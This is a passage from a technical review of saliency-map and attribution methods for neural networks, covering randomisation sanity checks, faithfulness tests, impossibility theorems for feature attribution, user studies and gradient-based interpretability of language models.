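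Integrated Gradients and gradient times input preserve the outline for a simpler reason: they multiply by the input. The black background around a white digit therefore stays at zero whatever the weights are. Random weights scramble the signs of the other values, but bright pixels still tend to get larger values, positive or negative, than dim ones, so the signed correlation collapses while the unsigned one does not. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying images by random vectors instead of gradients. The image's structure dominated the result, especially when most of its pixels were zero.

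Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much the multiplication matters by computing Integrated Gradients with and without it. As they randomised the layers of an Inception network, the maps without the multiplication looked random from about the third layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was roughly half that of the maps with it. For text, they used BERT, a language model that they had trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Both versions of the attributions changed as soon as they randomised the first layer. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and researchers usually add up the attributions over that list, so positive and negative values cancel and no outline survives. The samples were small, with ten random draws per layer and ten examples, but the mechanism is clear enough.

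The multiplication is not a mistake, because a black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black baseline, whether the network is trained or random. The outline therefore belongs in both maps. Without the multiplication, the map goes back to measuring sensitivity instead of contribution. The outline can still mislead readers, who cannot tell from it whether the network has learned anything. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in 2018 that the method passes the test if the signs are kept. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) supports their reply, as do the signed curves in the original paper.

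### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Guided Backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave one in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed a random network with one layer of small filters, a ReLU after each filter, and random output weights that combine the results into class scores. They proved that, with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map for any class is approximately the image itself, whereas the plain gradient is approximately noise.

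The proof is easiest to follow for a single image patch. The backward pass uses only the filters that responded positively to the patch, and each of these, though random, slightly resembles it. Averaging many of them cancels their random differences and leaves a copy of the patch. The plain gradient first multiplies each filter by its output weight, which is negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel too. Guided Backpropagation discards the filters with negative weights, so the copies add up.

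(This may seem to contradict the single-filter network, in which the plain gradient marked edges even without training. But that network gives every position the same output weight, so flat regions get uniform values. In the network of Nie and colleagues, every position has its own random weights.)

The averaging works with a realistic number of filters only if the filters are small. About a thousand filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for a close copy of the image. When Nie and colleagues connected every unit to the whole image, 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 small filters.

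Training does change the map somewhat. In a random VGG-16, another image classifier, Guided Backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of a photographed cat. In the trained network it left out much of the background, which lacked the edges and other patterns that trained filters respond to. The map therefore depends on the learned weights, mainly those of the early layers, but hardly on the class. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 images, and the two maps differed far less with Guided Backpropagation than with the plain gradient. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same, so it did not show what had changed the classification.

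### Whether the choice of pictures decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the original tests used unsuitable images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may reasonably highlight it too. Similar maps would then not be evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, many of which show one centred object, may have the same problem. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both what the trained model learns and which images the testers use.

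They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to look somewhere in particular:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, the Guided Backpropagation map from this network clearly differed from the map from a random one.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other.
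- They combined two photographs into one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a fixed group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. The maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, and the maps for a random network highlighted both halves.

Plain and guided backpropagation did about equally well on all of these. The evidence is only example images, so it is hard to say how often the maps would look like this. But a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model.

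These results are not enough to restore confidence in Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, but Nie and colleagues found the more serious problem when they compared one network's maps for different classes. A map can depend on the network and still be nearly the same for "panda" and "busby". The modified test is also easier to pass, because a method only has to respond to the model on some task, and Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. Someone with an ordinary photograph of a single object still can't tell from a Guided Backpropagation map whether the network is any good.

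The result also depends on the network. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the tests on three object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them, and found that the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of method. Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to alter and returns the ordinary gradient. On an older detector, Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high. The paper's captions call these maps a failure, but its text counts every method as passing. The test has no agreed threshold for how much a map must change to pass.

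### What the scores reward

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between weight randomisation and tests meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model computes and not just what looks plausible to people. In their faithfulness test, they covered the 30 highest-valued patches of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the class score fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although it had ranked below them under weight randomisation. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which five of the paper's six authors had helped to invent, also clearly beat those three methods. LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

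One weakness of the blurring test, which Binder and colleagues recognise, is that it shows the network unnatural images. The test may also favour methods that redraw edges, since blurring a detailed patch removes more information than blurring a patch of sky. The reported rankings do not include an edge detector, which would have been a useful comparison. However, Binder and colleagues' two criticisms of the randomisation test do not depend on this experiment.

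One concerns SSIM. Part of its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the values vary within a patch of each map, σ_AB measures how far the two patches vary together, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero, and the whole fraction is small. The randomisation test treats a low score as good. A program that ignored the classifier and printed fresh noise every time would therefore get close to the best possible result. Adebayo and colleagues' own comparison shows the problem: an SSIM near zero is what they measured between real maps and noise.

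A map can therefore pass the test without explaining anything, as the noise printer's does. Gradients in deep networks often behave much like noise, which may partly account for the plain gradient's good scores. Ranking the methods by how low their similarity falls favors the noisiest ones.

The other criticism is that the test randomises the top layers first, and while the lower layers are intact, the network still has much of what it learned. If the lower layers discard information about the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, whether trained or random, and a correct map leaves the lake dark in both cases. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential when the upper layers are random. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing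 more to a positive result in a unit with random weights.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed either. An accurate map should change little if the network still does much the same thing, so an accurate method can fail at this stage.

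This objection is strong against judging methods by how quickly their maps change, but weaker once every layer is random. The nearly identical X-ray maps came from a trained network and a completely random one, so lower layers left intact cannot explain the similarity. Binder and colleagues still recommend the test, but only for deciding whether randomisation affects a map at all, not for choosing between methods that pass.

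### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the scoring. To reduce noise, their first revision averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained network with the randomised one from the bottom layer up. As expected, gradient methods did worse than before, and Guided Backpropagation's scores barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

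The other revision drops the comparison of maps. It sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights become random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The score is based on the idea that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should be more disorderly than a trained network's. It ranks Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order.

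That reversal deserves little weight. A histogram does not record where the values are, so a map that moved from the dog to the telephone box but kept the same mix of values would score zero for change. Hedström and colleagues also included random maps as a control, and in some settings these ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. They also measured how reliable the tests were, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, and the revisions usually scored somewhat higher.

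The maps from all ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tried changed at least a little when the weights were randomized. All ten methods therefore pass the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend, including Guided Backpropagation, which failed most clearly in 2018. Because that version sets no threshold for how much a map must change, it excludes only methods that ignore the network entirely, as an edge detector does.

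## Whether the map shows the reasons for a decision

Passing the randomisation tests is only a minimum requirement for a saliency map. People who recommend these maps often conflate three claims: that the map is a correct derivative, that it is faithful to the model's reasons, and that it helps the person reading it. A correct derivative can still be unfaithful if it is the derivative of the wrong quantity.

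### A score can change while the decision stays the same

A classifier compares class scores, so its decision depends only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single score can therefore contain a component that does not affect the decision.

Take a classifier with two classes and an image with two pixels, x₁ on the animal and x₂ in a corner:

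S_dog = 2x₁ and S_cat = −x₁

The probability of "dog" depends only on the difference between the scores, 3x₁. The gradient of the dog score is (2, 0), so the map is bright on the animal and dark in the corner. Adding 10x₂ to both scores leaves the difference at 3x₁, so the new classifier gives the same probabilities as the old one for every image. But the gradient of the dog score is now (2, 10), and the corner is the brightest part of the map. Any other function of the image added to both scores would also cancel, so a developer who wanted to hide what a classifier relies on could give it almost any map.

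This affects every method that starts from one class score, including the original gradient map, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are also affected when applied to a score. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the trick on VGG19, a standard image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's scores highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while heatmaps computed from its probabilities did not change.

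The gradient of a probability therefore avoids the problem, as does the gradient of the difference between two scores, because the added function cancels. Simonyan and colleagues had preferred scores because a probability also responds to features of the other classes. That is a drawback when the question is which features the network associates with dogs, but not when it is why the network classified an image as "dog" rather than "cat".

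Using probabilities brings back the saturation problem, though. With two classes, the gradient of the dog probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score difference. At p = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001, so the map keeps its pattern, but small errors can obscure it. Srinivas and Fleuret also showed that adding a fine ripple to the output can change the gradient a lot while hardly changing the output itself. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the output by at most 0.001 but the slope by up to 10.

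Ordinary classifiers have no added corner term, so the argument does not prove that their maps mislead, but it leaves open why those maps look sensible at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that they do because a class score also reflects how typical the image is of its class, which the decision does not require. To test this, they trained one network with a penalty that pushed its scores to track typicality. They then used its gradients to choose unimportant pixels, deleted those pixels, and measured how well a standard network still classified the images. The standard network stayed more accurate when they chose pixels with the penalized network's gradients than with its own. The penalized network had the better maps but was the less accurate classifier, at 72.2% against 78.0%, so a clear map is not a sign of a good classifier.

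### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated Gradients was meant to improve on the gradient by using information from beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this has a drawback. Their theorems cover any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that approximates Shapley values, usually with training examples as the baseline.

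Suppose a model scores loan applications, and one of its terms depends only on income, scaled so that the applicant's income is 1 and the baseline is 0. In model A, this term falls from 0 to −1 at the halfway point, climbs back to 0 at an income of 1, and keeps climbing. Model B has the same curve upside down. Under the two properties, the attribution for income must be the term's value at 1 minus its value at 0, which is zero for both models. Yet a slightly higher income would increase the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. If the curve instead rises to 2 at the halfway point, falls to 1 at the applicant's income, and keeps falling, income gets a positive attribution even though a slightly higher income would lower the score.

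The proof generalises this to any case where at least part of the baseline lies away from the input and the possible models include bent curves like these, as neural networks do. Then, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both. So no rule for reading the attribution can be guaranteed to predict better than a guess whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether the output depends on the feature locally at all. But for small enough changes, the plain gradient always shows correctly whether the output depends on the feature.

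*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising because a simple summary cannot capture a very complicated function, but the loan curves are not complicated. A better objection is that the theorem concerns worst-case models, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, though, and people who look at a saliency map usually care about regions.

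The theorems don't rule out other uses of saliency maps. Integrated Gradients still divides the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input among the input features. Researchers can also often answer a specific question about a feature directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of pixels being tested, so the test suits someone who already suspects that the watermark matters.

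### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

A map would be most valuable for revealing a problem that nobody suspects yet. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a case in which maps revealed such a problem. They used maps from layer-wise relevance propagation to compare two classifiers trained on the same collection of 9,963 photographs. For horses, the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The maps of an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a text tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag weakened that classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

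The researchers formed the hypothesis from the map and confirmed it by cutting and pasting. Looking at maps one by one was not always enough. The neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of their pictures. The researchers missed this when they inspected the maps by eye and found it only when a program sorted the maps into clusters.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a spurious cue (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur) to one class of training pictures, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation,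 and used SSIM to score the similarity of maps.

If a user knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it, the maps highlighted it. On the X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag alone was between 0.65 and 0.81. But maps from a normal model that didn't use the tag also scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. All four methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the user knew about it.

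To simulate a user who did not know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of normal and tag-dependent models on X-rays without tags. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their similarity scores support this less clearly. The score was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the maps did change. But a user with one model has no normal model for comparison, and two noisy gradient maps would differ anyway.

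The same paper reports a study in which 200 people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people not warned about planted cues, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps raised doubts but not enough for people to reject the model. Among people who were warned, the median with SmoothGrad was also 3, and only a method that tests for concepts named in advance lowered it to 2. The subtitle of a 2022 follow-up, *Explainer Divergence Scores*, is more hopeful: "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations".

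### Whether maps improve people's judgements

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. Of those 47, 55.3% found a benefit, 29.8% found a harmful effect and 70.2% found no effect on at least one measure. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes, and they do not measure how large the effects were.

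The task explains much of the variation in whether maps help people. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for bugs or biases in a classifier. They rarely helped people classify pictures, whether laypeople sorting birds or experts reading medical images. The few studies that found a benefit in classification measured it against random guessing. Maps can also make people trust a wrong answer, and in one study they led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

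Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the most informative experiment for comparing the two kinds of saliency map, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and asked them to learn to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, usually alongside maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. One control group saw visual saliency maps, which depend on the picture and not on the classifier.

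One classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, another was trained to distinguish two families of leaves, and a third often confused the two species of fox it was meant to tell apart. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after the third round. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| What participants saw | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
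| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Visual saliency map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient map | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM maps helped greatly when the clue was a patch of snow, but no method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights an ear on both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to the ear's length, shape or colour. Methods that scored better on a standard test of faithfulness were no more useful to people, so developers can't assume that improving a method's score will make it more useful.

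In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy on 912 images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they had Grad-CAM maps. But they always read the images without maps first, so some or all of the gain may have come from seeing the images a second time. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the explanations they rated. One surgeon objected that a map shows where the system is looking but not whether it is confident. These are opinions rather than measurements of performance.

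### Whether a good map looks like human gaze

Some researchers judge a classifier's map by how closely it matches where people look. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) treat eye-tracking data as the ground truth for maps of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They compare three kinds of network without training any of them on gaze. Their ranking of the networks is hard to interpret because they used different map methods for different networks, so a poor match could come from the network or the map method. The ranking also depends on the measure. One kind of network produced maps that overlapped almost completely with gaze on one score but had almost no correlation with it on another.

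Scoring a gradient map by how well it matches human gaze evaluates it as if it were a visual saliency map. Gaze is the right standard for a model of human attention, but it is the right standard for an explanation only if the classifier uses the same evidence as people, and users often want to find out whether it does. People looking at a wolf in the snow will mostly look at the wolf. If the classifier relies on the snow, the map that best matches their gaze will show the wrong reason for its decision.

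Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tested whether maps that resemble human gaze are more faithful. They recorded the eye movements of people naming or explaining the objects in 144 photographs. They measured faithfulness much as Binder and colleagues had, by deleting or restoring parts of each picture in the order given by a map. Gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps. When they tuned a map method to imitate gaze, its maps became more like the gaze maps but, in most cases, slightly less faithful.

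For networks that detect vehicles in street scenes, the result was largely the opposite. Gaze maps were usually more faithful than maps from existing methods, and imitating gaze improved faithfulness. This makes sense if people and detectors both need to find the cars and the existing maps were poor. Even so, across individual pictures the correlation between a map's similarity to gaze and its faithfulness was at most 0.18. Agreement with gaze shows that a map highlights places people look at, but a separate test, such as covering those places, is needed to show whether the network uses them.

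### The same questions inside language models

Researchers now use gradients to study the internal components of language models as well as their inputs. To find out which components produced an answer, they can copy one component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another and see how the output changes. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates this effect for all components at once by multiplying each one's change in activity by the gradient of the output. It is much faster than copying them one at a time, but like gradient times input, it can fail where the model's response has levelled off, and so miss important components.

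*Attribution graphs* trace the steps between a prompt and an answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of a language model with a more readable substitute and calculated how much each feature in it contributed to the next. When Anthropic's researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included an intermediate step for Texas. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which, as with the horse tag, is stronger evidence than the picture alone that the model relied on that step.

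Researchers have also applied the random-weights control to *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features received about the same automated interpretability scores as features from trained models, so a high score is not evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.
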